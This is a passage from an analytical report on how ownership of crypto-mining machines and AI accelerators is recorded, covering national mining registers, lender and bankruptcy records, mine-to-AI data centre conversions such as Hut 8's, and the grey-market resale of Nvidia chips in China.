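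Licensed miners still compete with unlicensed ones. Forbes.kz's *От гаражей к дата-центрам* (2026) reports that an industry once associated with garages, greenhouses and abandoned factories has become a more regular business, but that the change is far from complete. Some illegal mines stole as much electricity as a large city uses, according to a Kazakh watchdog quoted by CryptoRank. By definition, the 415,000 doesn't include unlicensed miners' machines, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

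### Registers in Russia, Iran and Kyrgyzstan

Russia has separate registers for miners and for operators, the companies that run mining sites for others. Its tax service opened an online system for both registers in late 2024, and the law requires miners and operators to register, according to Acsour's *«MiningReestr»* (2024). Private individuals are exempt if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to run two S19s continuously.

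The Federal Tax Service also asks about hardware. *Методика формирования файла со сведениями по ст. 86.5 НК РФ*, its guide to the reports that operators file, has sections for the site, the miner and the equipment. *Методика формирования файла отчета майнера*, its guide to miners' own reports, also has a section for equipment. When a miner rents space, the tax service should therefore receive two descriptions of the same machines and be able to compare them.

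Acsour's *A registry of mining equipment has appeared* (August 2025) reported that the energy ministry, the tax service and the digital ministry had compiled the country's first official register of mining equipment. They sent it to regions with a lot of mining, mainly to help identify who was using electricity to mine. Machines on the register come under special electricity tariffs, which may discourage some owners from declaring them.

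Deputy finance minister Ivan Chebeskov said in June 2025 that only about 30% of Russian miners had registered. Outsiders can't check the figure, because the government doesn't publish the contents of the registers. According to Garant's *Procedure for providing information from the register of cryptocurrency miners* (2025), the government provides them to state agencies, courts and the central bank, among others. A Russian tax inspector may therefore know who owns a machine even if a foreign researcher can't find out.

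Iran's licences covered an even smaller share of its miners. The country legalised mining in 2019 for companies with a permit from the industry ministry. In May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for the summer because of power cuts, and said that about 85% of it was unlicensed. In October 2025 the head of Tehran province's electricity distributor said that more than 95% of about 427,000 active machines were unlicensed. Officials have blamed illegal miners for power cuts, so they have a reason to favour high estimates, but both figures suggest that most owners never applied for a licence.

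The Cambridge map was also a poor guide to Iran. It recorded 3.75 EH/s there in August 2021, while the summer ban was in force, and only 0.23 EH/s in January 2022, during a second ban. The data don't show whether miners switched off their machines, sold them or started using VPNs.

Kyrgyzstan's register is small but more open. It lists 11 companies, and the regulator had suspended the licences of four, according to Akchabar's *Four crypto mining farms' licenses suspended in Kyrgyzstan* (2026). The article also names the founder of a company with foreign investors, so at least some ownership information is public.

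### The American survey that stopped after a month

The United States had no national list of cryptocurrency mines in January 2024, when its Energy Information Administration (EIA) obtained emergency permission to run a mandatory survey of mining companies. The agency had found 137 mining facilities through its own research. It wanted to know how much electricity they used, because a rising bitcoin price was encouraging more mining while winter storms were straining the grid.

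The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on 22 February, arguing that there was no emergency and that the agency had wrongly skipped the usual public comment period. They also said that members would have to hand over confidential business information. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey the next day. On 1 March the agency agreed to drop it, destroy the answers it had already received and start again with a public consultation.

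The lawsuit was about how the EIA had introduced the survey, and the court never decided whether the government may collect this kind of information. The case does show how quickly companies can stop a rushed reporting requirement. The survey would have been a poor record of ownership anyway, because it was about electricity. A company could have sold every machine to a new owner at the same site without changing the site's power use.

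### What lenders recorded

Listed companies publish much more about their machines than private ones do, because investors and lenders have money at stake. They report how much computing power they have, what they have ordered and what they have borrowed. But 59% of the companies in the Cambridge survey were private.

When an American miner borrows against its machines, the lender normally files a public notice with a state government. The notice lists the borrower, the lender and the property that secures the loan, so that other lenders know somebody already has a claim on it. It can describe the property as broadly as "all equipment" and doesn't have to include serial numbers, so it often doesn't show which machines the miner pledged or where they are.

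Ownership of a large fleet is easiest to see when a borrower can't pay. Stronghold Digital Mining, a Pennsylvania company, had about 40,000 mining machines in 2022. It had borrowed $67 million from the finance company NYDIG to buy 26,000 of them, or nearly $2,600 per machine. Tully (2022), in *For the company behind one of last year's buzziest crypto IPOs*, explains that the machines were the only security for the loan and that Stronghold had not guaranteed it. If Stronghold stopped paying, NYDIG could take the machines but had no claim on the company's other assets.

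By August 2022 the same machines would have cost less than $50 million to buy. Stronghold agreed to send all 26,000 to NYDIG, which cancelled the whole $67 million debt. Stronghold was running only about a third of its machines in June, and it could earn more by selling its electricity to the grid. It planned to keep about 15,000 machines and buy others later at lower prices. Its chief executive, Greg Beard, said that many miners could not return their machines like this.

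NYDIG also acquired other fleets. In January 2023 Greenidge, a miner in New York State, reduced its debt by giving NYDIG machines with a combined hashrate of about 2.8 EH/s, equal to roughly 29,000 S19s. Greenidge continued to run them for a fee, so the machines changed owners without moving. The next month Core Scientific, which was in bankruptcy, agreed to give NYDIG about 27,000 machines to settle a debt of about $39 million.

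In each of these cases, investors or the court could see the old owner, the new owner and the approximate number of machines. Bankruptcy courts require companies to list their property and debts, and usually have to approve large sales. But NYDIG is a private company. If it later sold the machines to another private company, neither would normally have had to announce the sale, so the public record of who owned them could end with NYDIG.

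### MineOne and its land in Wyoming

A record of the first buyer isn't much help if nobody checks who owns that buyer. Chinese nationals owned most of MineOne, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. In June 2022 it bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where it later mined bitcoin. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such purchases for security risks, learned of this one from a public tip. On 13 May 2024, almost two years after the purchase, President Joe Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land within 120 days and remove its equipment within 90. The government was concerned about the location and about the foreign-made equipment, which it said could be useful for spying.

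MineOne had not told the committee about the purchase, but this doesn't prove that it was hiding anything, because the rules for land near military bases rely on buyers to notify the committee voluntarily. Ownership of land is also better recorded than ownership of machines, since American counties keep public records of who owns each plot. But those records can name a company without showing who owns it, and the government acted on MineOne's purchase only after somebody pointed out the connection.

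### Which owners were visible

The records differ in what they contain and in what happens to them after a resale.

| Record | Names the owner? | Location | After a resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Hong Kong exports | No, in published data | Country of first delivery | No change unless the machine leaves China or Hong Kong again |
| Cambridge's map | No | Country, if the miner doesn't use a VPN | Can show a new country, but not a new owner |
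| Kazakhstan's register | Yes, for licensed miners | Mining site | Up to date only if the miners involved report the sale |
| Russia's registers | Yes, for registered miners, but not publicly | Mining site | Up to date only if the miners involved report the sale |
| American company and court records | Yes, for listed or bankrupt companies | Sometimes | Often ends when a private buyer takes over |

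The most visible owners were large companies that had sold shares, borrowed money or applied for a licence. Private companies were harder to see, and people who bought a few used machines hardly appeared anywhere. Most owners of the graphics cards that mined Ethereum also hardly appeared, because Kazakhstan's hardware register and Russia's registers began only after the Merge, and few hobbyists would have borrowed against their cards or published accounts.

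Most of these owners had no duty to tell the public what they owned, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that they were hiding it. Some certainly were hiding it, such as miners in China who used VPNs after the ban and people who stole electricity in Kazakhstan. But a Texan who sold two old machines to a neighbour would be just as hard to find, and would have broken no rule by not disclosing the sale.

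## What happens to the hardware when a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data centre?

When a company converts a bitcoin mine into an AI data centre, it keeps the land and the power connection, removes the mining machines and rebuilds most of the rest. Bitcoin ASICs can't run AI models, so the site needs AI accelerators, which arrive months or years later and often have a different owner from the mining machines. Companies have published a lot about the rent they expect from these sites, but little about where the old machines went or who owns the new chips.

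### What stays and what has to change

A mine's most valuable asset is its connection to the electricity grid. Grid connections are the main bottleneck for new AI data centres in the United States, according to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on company filings. A mine already has a working connection and a substation that lowers the grid's voltage to a usable level.

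Most of the mine's other equipment is unsuitable for an AI data centre. A mine can do without backup power because a bitcoin machine loses only its current guess when the power fails. But a power cut while thousands of chips are training an AI model can waste hours of work, so an AI data centre needs batteries and generators. It also needs a much faster network to link its chips.

Cooling has to change too. A recent bitcoin machine uses about 3.5 kilowatts, and many mines cool their machines by blowing air through rows of them. One rack of Nvidia's recent accelerators can use more than 100 kilowatts. Air can't carry that much heat away from such a small space, so pipes have to bring liquid to the chips.

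Some newer mines need less work to convert. Hut 8's Vega site in Texas, which started up in mid-2025, can use 205 MW and already has liquid-cooled racks. In its results for that quarter, Hut 8 said the design narrowed the gap between air-cooled mines and liquid-cooled GPU data centres. But it classed Vega as Tier I, the industry's lowest grade for reliability, so an AI tenant would probably want more backup equipment.

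Only part of a site's grid power reaches the chips, because cooling and other equipment need some of it. Beacon Point, another Hut 8 campus in Texas, is a 1,000 MW site with 704 MW of computing capacity under contract, according to 中财网's Chinese financial news report *Hut 8签98亿AI数据中心15年大单 股价早盘涨5%* (2026). Some companies quote grid power for their AI deals and others quote computing capacity, so the megawatts in two announcements may not be comparable.

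A mine's investors can also delay a conversion. Soluna, which runs mines in Texas, wanted to send the power from two of them to planned AI buildings. Its partner, the private equity firm Spring Lane Capital, had rights that could have interfered with the plan. On 3 December 2026, Soluna announced that Spring Lane would give up those rights for $10 million and stakes of 8% to 9.5% in the new projects, Basis Desk reported. Both mines were still running at the time.

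Some sites go a long time between shutting down their mining machines and running AI chips. Keel Infrastructure, formerly called Bitfarms, finished shutting down its American mines in the second quarter of 2026 but had no AI revenue yet, according to TheEnergyMag. Cipher Digital closed its Black Pearl mine in February and also had no AI revenue yet.

A converted site is also unlikely to return to mining quickly, according to TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026). In earlier slumps, miners could leave idle machines on their racks and switch them back on when the bitcoin price recovered. After a conversion, the machines would need a new site.

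### How much hashrate the listed mining companies lost

TheEnergyMag tracks listed mining companies by their realised hashrate, which it calculates from the number of bitcoin each company produces. The table shows the figures it published in August 2026. The last row is the whole network minus the tracked companies.

| | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked companies | 368.3 EH/s | 319.0 EH/s | −13.4% |
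| Tracked companies without Bitdeer | 324.6 EH/s | 255.9 EH/s | −21.2% |
| Cango | 44.8 EH/s | 16.5 EH/s (estimate) | −63% |
| Whole network | 1,071 EH/s | 957 EH/s | −10.6% |
| Everyone else | 702.7 EH/s | 638.0 EH/s | −9.2% |

The 49.3 EH/s that the tracked companies lost equals the hashrate of about 210,000 Antminer S21 Pros or 520,000 of the older S19s. The number of machines that left their sites could be lower, because realised hashrate also falls when a company switches machines off for a few hours to save electricity. It could also be higher, because some companies were adding new machines while removing old ones.

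There is little sign that other miners immediately put the unplugged machines to use. Miners outside the tracked group also lost hashrate. Bitdeer grew by 44%, but it makes its own machines, and American Bitcoin, which was also expanding, bought new ones from Bitmain. Some buyers may have replaced even older machines with second-hand ones, but most of that trade would not show up in these totals.

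AI can't explain the whole decline. If it were the only cause, miners without AI tenants should have kept their machines running or added more, but the rest of the network shrank almost as fast as the tracked group. Mining had also become much less profitable. Bitcoin's price fell from $125,000 in October 2025 to about $58,500 at the end of June 2026, according to Four Pillars. At one point in June, a petahash per second (1,000 TH/s) of mining capacity earned less than $28 a day, and many miners already lose money when it earns in the low $30s.

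Electricity also became more expensive. CoinDesk attributed most of the first-quarter drop to the conflict between Iran and the United States, which pushed up energy prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran conflict forces Bitcoin mining operators to pivot to AI infrastructure*.

Cango lost the most hashrate, an estimated 28.3 EH/s, and most of that loss seems to have had little to do with AI. The company was shutting down or moving machines to cut costs, and it was also leasing out hashrate, meaning that a customer pays for the computing and receives the bitcoin while the machines stay in place. Its AI plans were much smaller. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%*, a September article about a different group of companies, mentions a single 3 MW site.

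The link with AI is clearer at Core Scientific, Cipher, Keel and TeraWulf, which cleared mining sites to make room for it. The September article estimates that renting space to AI companies earns a median of $174.90 per megawatt-hour. Bitmain's newest liquid-cooled machine would earn $179.13, and an S21 Pro would earn $113.45. But mining income changes every day, and the miner has to pay for electricity out of it. An AI tenant normally signs for years and may pay for its own electricity.

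### What the companies did with their machines

The companies' filings show that they wrote down, stored or planned to sell machines, but usually not where the machines went.

Core Scientific reduced the book value of its mining equipment by $151.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's May article. It wrote off another $114.9 million of mining infrastructure. Such a write-down, called an impairment, means that a company expects to recover less from an asset than the value recorded in its accounts. The impaired machines may still be running or may have been scrapped. Core Scientific plans to leave bitcoin mining by 31 December 2026, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026), so it will soon have to decide what to do with its remaining machines.

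After closing its Black Pearl mine, Cipher listed machines with a book value of $30.8 million as held for sale, meaning it intended to sell them whether or not it had a buyer. Its realised hashrate fell by 5.4 EH/s from the fourth quarter to the first. If the machines for sale account for that fall, their book value was about $5.70 per TH/s, compared with the $16.20 per TH/s that American Bitcoin agreed in February to pay for new machines. The comparison is rough because Cipher closed the mine partway through the quarter and may have moved some machines to other sites.

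At the end of March, TeraWulf owned about 54,100 machines, of which 35,500 were operating at its Lake Mariner site in New York State. It described the other 18,600 as under maintenance, awaiting disposal or on standby to replace machines under repair, but didn't say how many were in each group.

CleanSpark's managers said they might sell or relocate older machines once their AI sites were fully running. The company therefore still had a use for the machines, and a sale could be a year or more away.

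The value of this hardware is uncertain. In 2025 American Bitcoin agreed to pay up to $320 million for 14.86 EH/s of new machines, or about $21.50 per TH/s. At that price, replacing the 68.7 EH/s that the tracked companies other than Bitdeer lost would cost about $1.5 billion. At American Bitcoin's February 2026 price it would cost $1.1 billion. Even that price overstates the market value of what the company paid, because it paid mostly in bitcoin, which Bitmain agreed to value at about $125,900 each when the market price was below $70,000, according to TheEnergyMag's *American Bitcoin Secured Bitmain Miners at Implied 44% Discount Using BTC Collateral* (2026). Used machines would be worth less than new ones, particularly if several large companies sold at the same time.

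Selling the mining machines would require buyers with spare electricity. The investment firm VanEck, which holds bitcoin, expects governments with unused hydropower and gas to take over from American miners as their "natural successor". This is a forecast and doesn't show that any machines have reached those countries.

### Hut 8 tells American Bitcoin to move out

The removal at Hut 8 is the best-documented recent case. In 2025, Hut 8 started the mining company American Bitcoin with Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr. and became its exclusive provider of space for mining machines. By late 2026, American Bitcoin owned machines with a combined hashrate of 28.1 EH/s, of which 25.0 EH/s was at Hut 8's sites, according to CoinLab's *American Bitcoin to get up to $460M from Hut 8* (2026).

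On 27 November 2026 Hut 8 and American Bitcoin agreed that Hut 8 could pay American Bitcoin to give up this space. Hut 8 gave notice the same day that it wanted back about 200 MW, enough to run 14.9 EH/s of mining machines. American Bitcoin has 45 days from receiving a notice to clear the space, according to Basis Desk, so it has to move more than half of its fleet by 11 January 2027.

The notice doesn't name the site, but *Hut 8 serves 'removal notice' to Trump-linked American Bitcoin* (Tomlin, 2026) identifies it as very likely Vega. The size of the fleet supports this, since in 2025 American Bitcoin took over an agreement to buy up to 17,280 liquid-cooled machines with a combined hashrate of 14.86 EH/s, almost exactly the amount in the notice. American Bitcoin therefore probably has to move around 17,000 machines, each with a hashrate of about 860 TH/s, as much as nine S19s.

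Those machines have already been sold once without moving. Bitmain was Vega's first customer, and American Bitcoin bought 16,299 of the machines there in August 2025 under what the two companies called an "on-rack" agreement, according to TheEnergyMag's *American Bitcoin Exercises Bitmain Option, Pledging 2,234 BTC for 14 EH/s* (2025). The machines will now move to a new site under the same owner.

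American Bitcoin hasn't said where it will take the machines. The agreement ends Hut 8's exclusive arrangement, so American Bitcoin can look for cheaper power elsewhere, according to Reuters' *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026). Machines built for Vega's liquid cooling can't go into an ordinary air-cooled shed. The company would need a site with suitable pipes or time to install them, and 45 days isn't long for that. Some of the machines may spend part of 2027 in storage.

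American Bitcoin receives about $25 million whatever happens, $14 million when it has cleared the space, and then about $6.4 million a month for three years. The monthly payments roughly replace the income it would lose. At $28 a day per petahash per second, 14.9 EH/s would earn about $417,000 a day. Electricity for 200 MW would cost $216,000 a day at $45 per megawatt-hour, the median price in the Cambridge survey. That leaves about $6 million a month before other costs. American Bitcoin can earn more if it gets the machines running again. But half of each monthly payment goes towards its debt to Hut 8, according to Tomlin.

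If Hut 8 takes back all the space, the total could reach about $460 million. For now, the other 10.1 EH/s can keep running where it is.

Hut 8 stands to earn much more from AI than from mining. On 1 December Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with "a developer of frontier AI models", backed by about 200 MW of existing power capacity. It didn't name the tenant or the site, but the match in size suggests that the lease covers the space American Bitcoin is leaving. The lease should bring in an average of $400 million a year after the landlord's running costs, according to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Mining with the same power would leave about $73 million a year on the assumptions above.

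Hut 8 plans to finish the AI data centre in the second quarter of 2027, which could be less than six months after the machines leave. This is quick for a conversion, and Vega's existing liquid cooling may be one reason. The rent will start late if the work runs late, and Hut 8 has never built an AI data centre itself.

American Bitcoin, which owns the machines, and Hut 8, its landlord, aren't really independent. Hut 8 controls about 80% of the votes in American Bitcoin, and Asher Genoot is Hut 8's chief executive and American Bitcoin's executive chairman. Each company used a special committee to approve the deal. Hut 8 also includes American Bitcoin in its accounts as a subsidiary, so someone who reads only those accounts could count the machines as Hut 8's, while American Bitcoin's accounts list them as its own.

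### Who owns the chips that arrive

Former miners take one of two approaches to AI. Some offer colocation for a tenant's chips and usually don't own the chips themselves. Others buy or finance GPUs and sell computing time.

Core Scientific and TeraWulf are mainly landlords. Core Scientific earned $136.7 million from colocation in the second quarter of 2026, almost five times its mining revenue, according to TheEnergyMag's August article. Its main AI customer, CoreWeave, buys its own GPUs. TeraWulf earned $31.9 million from AI leases and $12.8 million from mining. One of its first tenants was the Emirati AI company G42, which took 70 MW in New York State, according to insights4vc's *Bitcoin Miners Pivot to AI Data Centers*. Some of the chips at a former bitcoin mine in the US may therefore have a foreign owner.

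IREN, Bitdeer and HIVE sell computing time. HIVE started with the graphics cards it had used to mine ether, while IREN and Bitdeer came from bitcoin mining, so they had to obtain GPUs. In September, TheEnergyMag reported that IREN had secured $2.8 billion of debt for GPUs. IREN would own the chips under an ordinary loan, but the finance company might legally own them under a finance lease. IREN would run the chips the same way in either case.

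The two kinds of business have very different revenues for the same amount of electricity. In TheEnergyMag's September estimates, most landlords made $140 to $200 per megawatt-hour, while IREN made about $807, HIVE $924 and Bitdeer $1,213. Much of the difference pays for the chips, the network and the software. Bitdeer's AI business still had higher costs than revenue.

An operator also takes the risk that its chips will lose value or stand idle. A landlord has much less to do with reselling chips. If CoreWeave replaces the GPUs in one of Core Scientific's buildings, CoreWeave decides where the old ones go, and Core Scientific's revenue may not change.

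### From Hut 8's land to Anthropic's models

More than two companies can be involved. At the Beacon Point campus in Texas, Hut 8 appears to be connected to the AI company Anthropic through at least one other company. In September, TheEnergyMag reported that Anthropic had made a $35 billion deal with Lambda, which rents out GPUs, and that the deal connected Nvidia to Hut 8's AI data centre in Texas. That data centre is presumably Beacon Point, because Hut 8 didn't announce the lease on its smaller 200 MW site until December.

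| Role | Company | What it or the press has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Hut 8 | Two 15-year leases for 704 MW, worth $19.6 billion |
| Tenant | Not named | It has an investment-grade credit rating and signed both leases |
| Cloud operator | Lambda | A $35 billion deal with Anthropic |
| Chip owner | Unclear | Hut 8 designed the first hall around Nvidia's hardware |
| Lender for the chips | Unclear | Nothing that identifies a lender |
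| AI customer | Anthropic | The value of its deal with Lambda |

Nvidia's role is the least certain part. It may be the unnamed tenant and let Lambda use the space, or it may supply the chips or help to finance them. Who owns the chips could depend on which of these is true.

Hut 8's disclosures give shareholders the details they need to value a lease. According to 中财网, Hut 8 said its new design fitted 57% more computing capacity on the same land with the same power, and that the first halls of the second phase would be ready from the second quarter of 2028. American listed companies must report important contracts, but Hut 8 could describe its tenant without naming it. Even a complete copy of a lease might not identify the chips, because a landlord rents out space and power, and the tenant can usually replace its hardware without signing a new lease.

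The companies that run the chips or lend against them would know the most about them. Lambda has to know which GPUs it runs, and a lender would want a list of the chips that secure its loan, as NYDIG presumably had for Stronghold's mining machines. Anthropic, which buys computing power, may not need to know who owns the hardware.

The smaller Hut 8 lease has similar gaps. Faisal (2026) explains in *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* that a subsidiary set up for the project will be the landlord and the tenant will pay for taxes, insurance and maintenance. Hut 8 expects to finance the building through the project itself, so a bank could have a claim on the building while a different lender has a claim on the chips.

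### Most of the signed capacity isn't running yet

The value of signed AI leases has grown quickly. Listed mining companies together had announced more than $70 billion of AI contracts by early 2026, according to ChainCatcher. By December, three companies alone had about $83 billion. Applied Digital, which began by hosting bitcoin machines, had more than $41 billion, Hut 8 had $35.4 billion, and CleanSpark had a single lease worth $6.6 billion.

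These totals cover 15 years or more and leave out renewals. Hut 8's total would rise to $89.1 billion if its tenants used every renewal option.

The capacity already in use is much smaller than the capacity leased. Core Scientific and TeraWulf don't need to report it in the same way, but it can be roughly estimated from their revenue. If they earned $140 to $200 per megawatt-hour in the second quarter, Core Scientific was renting out about 310 to 450 MW and TeraWulf about 70 to 100 MW. The Core Scientific estimate may be too high, because its colocation revenue could include fees for work on the buildings. By comparison, Hut 8 alone has signed leases for sites with about 1,530 MW of grid power.

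The other companies in TheEnergyMag's August article were further behind. Riot Platforms had $23.2 million of revenue from data centres in the second quarter and $113.7 million from mining. Bitdeer had $14 million from AI and $197.1 million from mining-related activities. Hut 8 and MARA had smaller amounts of computing revenue.

Much building is still to come. Six companies already earning regular revenue from AI hosting spent nearly 15 times that revenue on new buildings and equipment in one quarter, according to TheEnergyMag's September article. The spending figures cover each company's total investment, so some of the money may have gone into other projects.

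Some of the largest sites will take years to open. Applied Digital signed a $5.4 billion lease for 150 MW in November 2026 but doesn't expect to deliver any of that capacity until the first half of 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*). Many of the accelerators for these buildings probably don't exist yet.

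## Would data-centre AI chips change hands in the same way?

AI accelerators are unlikely to reach the second-hand market as suddenly as Ethereum miners' graphics cards could, because a few large companies own most of the accelerators and other customers still want them. But smuggling accelerators is far more profitable than smuggling mining hardware, and smugglers have probably already taken hundreds of thousands of accelerators into China. The mining cases are little help in predicting how many accelerators will come up for sale, but they are a better guide to how records fail after a resale.

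### How the hardware compares

The table compares Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card from 2025, with Bitmain's Antminer S21 Pro and Nvidia's B300, a recent accelerator.

| | RTX 5080 gaming card | Antminer S21 Pro | B300 accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $999 at launch | About $3,800 | About $69,000, with its share of the server |
| Power | 360 watts | 3.5 kilowatts | About 2.1 kilowatts, with its share of other equipment |
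| Units per megawatt | 2,800 | 285 | 480 |
| Hardware cost per megawatt | $2.8 million | $1.1 million | $33 million |
| Does one work alone? | Yes, in a home computer | Yes, with power and an internet connection | Normally works in a server of eight or a rack of 72 |
| Who can use it? | Gamers, designers, some miners and AI users | Miners only | Anyone with AI work and a suitable data centre |
| Who owns most of them? | Individuals, mostly unrecorded | Listed companies had about a third of bitcoin's hashrate in mid-2026 | Five companies had 71% of AI computing power in late 2025 |

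The B300 price comes from 华尔街见闻's *倒卖B300*, a Chinese report on the grey market, which puts an eight-chip server at about $550,000 from the factory. The chip's power figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which gives about 24,000 GB300s for a 50-megawatt cluster. The GB300 is the version of the B300 used in 72-chip racks. The S21 Pro's price is based on the $16.20 per TH/s that American Bitcoin agreed to pay in February 2026. The power figures for the gaming card and the mining machine leave out cooling, so a real site would hold fewer of them.

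The research group Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves.

### Why mining may overstate the risk

A hobbyist could sell a graphics card to someone who could use it the same day, but few people could use a second-hand B300 server. The server needs about 17 kilowatts, as much as five bitcoin mining machines, as well as cooling and a fast network connection.

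*AI Chip Lifespans*, an article from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that this limits the buyers to organisations that already run data centres. Many of these organisations are also the likely sellers, so in a downturn the companies best able to use the chips might be trying to sell their own.

Concentrated ownership also means fewer decisions to sell. Hundreds of thousands of people may have decided separately what to do with their graphics cards in 2022, whereas the five largest owners of accelerators could each plan a gradual replacement. But a sale by any one of them could be very large. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents, which count each chip by how many H100s would match its speed. The five companies would then have an average of about 3 million each, so one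 that sold a tenth of its chips would release the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

Lenders also have a claim on many accelerators. In December 2026 CoreWeave set terms for a six-year, $4.3 billion loan backed by GPUs for its contract with Meta, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*. CoreWeave says such loans can cover 70% to 100% of the spending on a deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, read seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that cash from each deal goes first to paying that deal's loan.

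A borrower normally needs the lender's consent to sell equipment that secures a loan, so at least two companies would know about a sale. But a lender that seizes the hardware can sell it privately, as happened with Stronghold's mining machines.

### Why mining may understate the risk

AI servers are heavy, but flying them abroad would cost little compared with their price. Nvidia's eight-chip DGX H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. If a B300 server weighs 150 kilograms, it is worth about $3,700 per kilogram at the factory price, compared with about $250 per kilogram for a new bitcoin mining machine. A Guangzhou company advertised air freight to miners at $9.37 per kilogram. At that rate, flying the B300 server abroad would cost about $1,400, or 0.3% of its price.

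American export controls, which stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, add a much larger reward for resale. In April 2026 dealers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan for a B300 server, according to 华尔街见闻. By 10 October they were asking more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million), more than four times the factory price. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the American price.

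The markup on Bitcoin machines was never close to this large. The difference between the factory and Shenzhen prices of two B300 servers would have paid for the $3.5 million charter flight that Luxor turned down during the 2025 tariff rush.

Even old accelerators are worth smuggling. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with A100s, a model about five years old, tripled in price in China to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown in June 2026. Tighter enforcement can therefore increase the profit for anyone who still gets chips through.

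Asking prices can be high even when few servers are changing hands. 华尔街见闻 followed a broker who spent about two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen and didn't complete one deal. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposed to be staying, and everyone he asked was also a broker. One seller would sell a single server only if the buyer also ordered eight for later delivery. A supposed buyer produced fake bank records. Newcomers to the trade included former bitcoin miners, restaurant owners and gold dealers. Counting offers would badly overstate the supply, as it might have done with graphics cards on Xianyu.

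Accelerators also have no equivalent of bitcoin's public hashrate. A smuggled accelerator that trains a model in a private data centre leaves no public trace. Researchers can compare the number of chips manufacturers ship with the number in known data centres, but the missing chips could be smuggled, in storage or in buildings the researchers missed.

### What could release many accelerators at once?

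The Merge ended the main use of a whole fleet of mining hardware on a date that owners knew in advance. The release of a new generation of AI chips is the most predictable of the possible triggers for resale, since Nvidia releases one roughly every year, but it doesn't make the old chips useless.

Electricity costs, which push old mining machines into retirement, matter much less for AI chips. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026. Even if it used 2 kilowatts with cooling, electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour would cost 9 cents an hour, about 3% of the rent. An owner who has run out of power or space may still replace H100s, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, but the H100s they sell could still make money elsewhere.

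A cloud company could also fail. CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels in October 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). At such levels, investors see a serious risk of not being repaid. In the mining failures of 2022, Greenidge kept running its machines for NYDIG, which suggests that a bankruptcy can change who owns a fleet without moving it. Creditors would have even more reason to leave accelerators in place if customers were still paying to use them.

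A general fall in demand for AI would be closer to the Merge, because it would hurt all owners at once. Long contracts would soften the effect at first. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies rent their largest clusters for four or five years, so a tenant with less work would still owe rent. If the tenant collapsed, the end of a single contract for 50 to 100 megawatts could free 24,000 to 48,000 chips.

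The closest thing to a real test began on 19 November 2026, when new American restrictions took effect for data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese customers. These data centres now need American licences to buy advanced chips and have 90 days to get them (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Malaysia told 117 approved data centre projects to comply.

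Some owners responded by looking for new tenants. Ronit Jain of Liquid Compute, which is building an exchange for computing power, said that Asian data centres were trying to sell their spare capacity to American customers. The hardware doesn't have to move, because the customers can use the chips over the internet. This resembles the way miners switched to other coins on the day of the Merge.

Others tried to sell the chips themselves. According to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), thousands of B300s reportedly went up for sale, and a dealer called GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales to the rule. In the same article, a Shenzhen seller said he also had Russian and Iranian customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds that banks have reportedly paused loans for affected projects, which could force more owners to sell.

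The effect on prices is unclear so far. On Liquid Compute's index, the hourly rent of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, still far above the $4.55 charged a year earlier. 凤凰网's *GPU现货积压，租金跌超30%！中国公司合法远程租用位于他国英伟达芯片被堵死* (2026) puts the fall in rents at more than 30%. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Yet new orders for B300s were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so buyers elsewhere had a reason to take the spare chips, whereas after the Merge no other coin could absorb all the cards.

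### What are used accelerators worth, and for how long?

Used accelerators have no equivalent of the eBay price record, because companies usually agree on prices privately. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024, more than new ones, before prices fell sharply. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* gives a value of $15,000 to $20,000 in 2026. HOBI disposes of old hardware for companies, so it has an interest in telling them that their hardware is valuable.

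If both figures are right, used H100s lost 60–70% of their value in about two years, while popular mining cards lost about 60% in the year before the Merge. But the $50,000 price was a peak, which makes the H100's fall look steeper.

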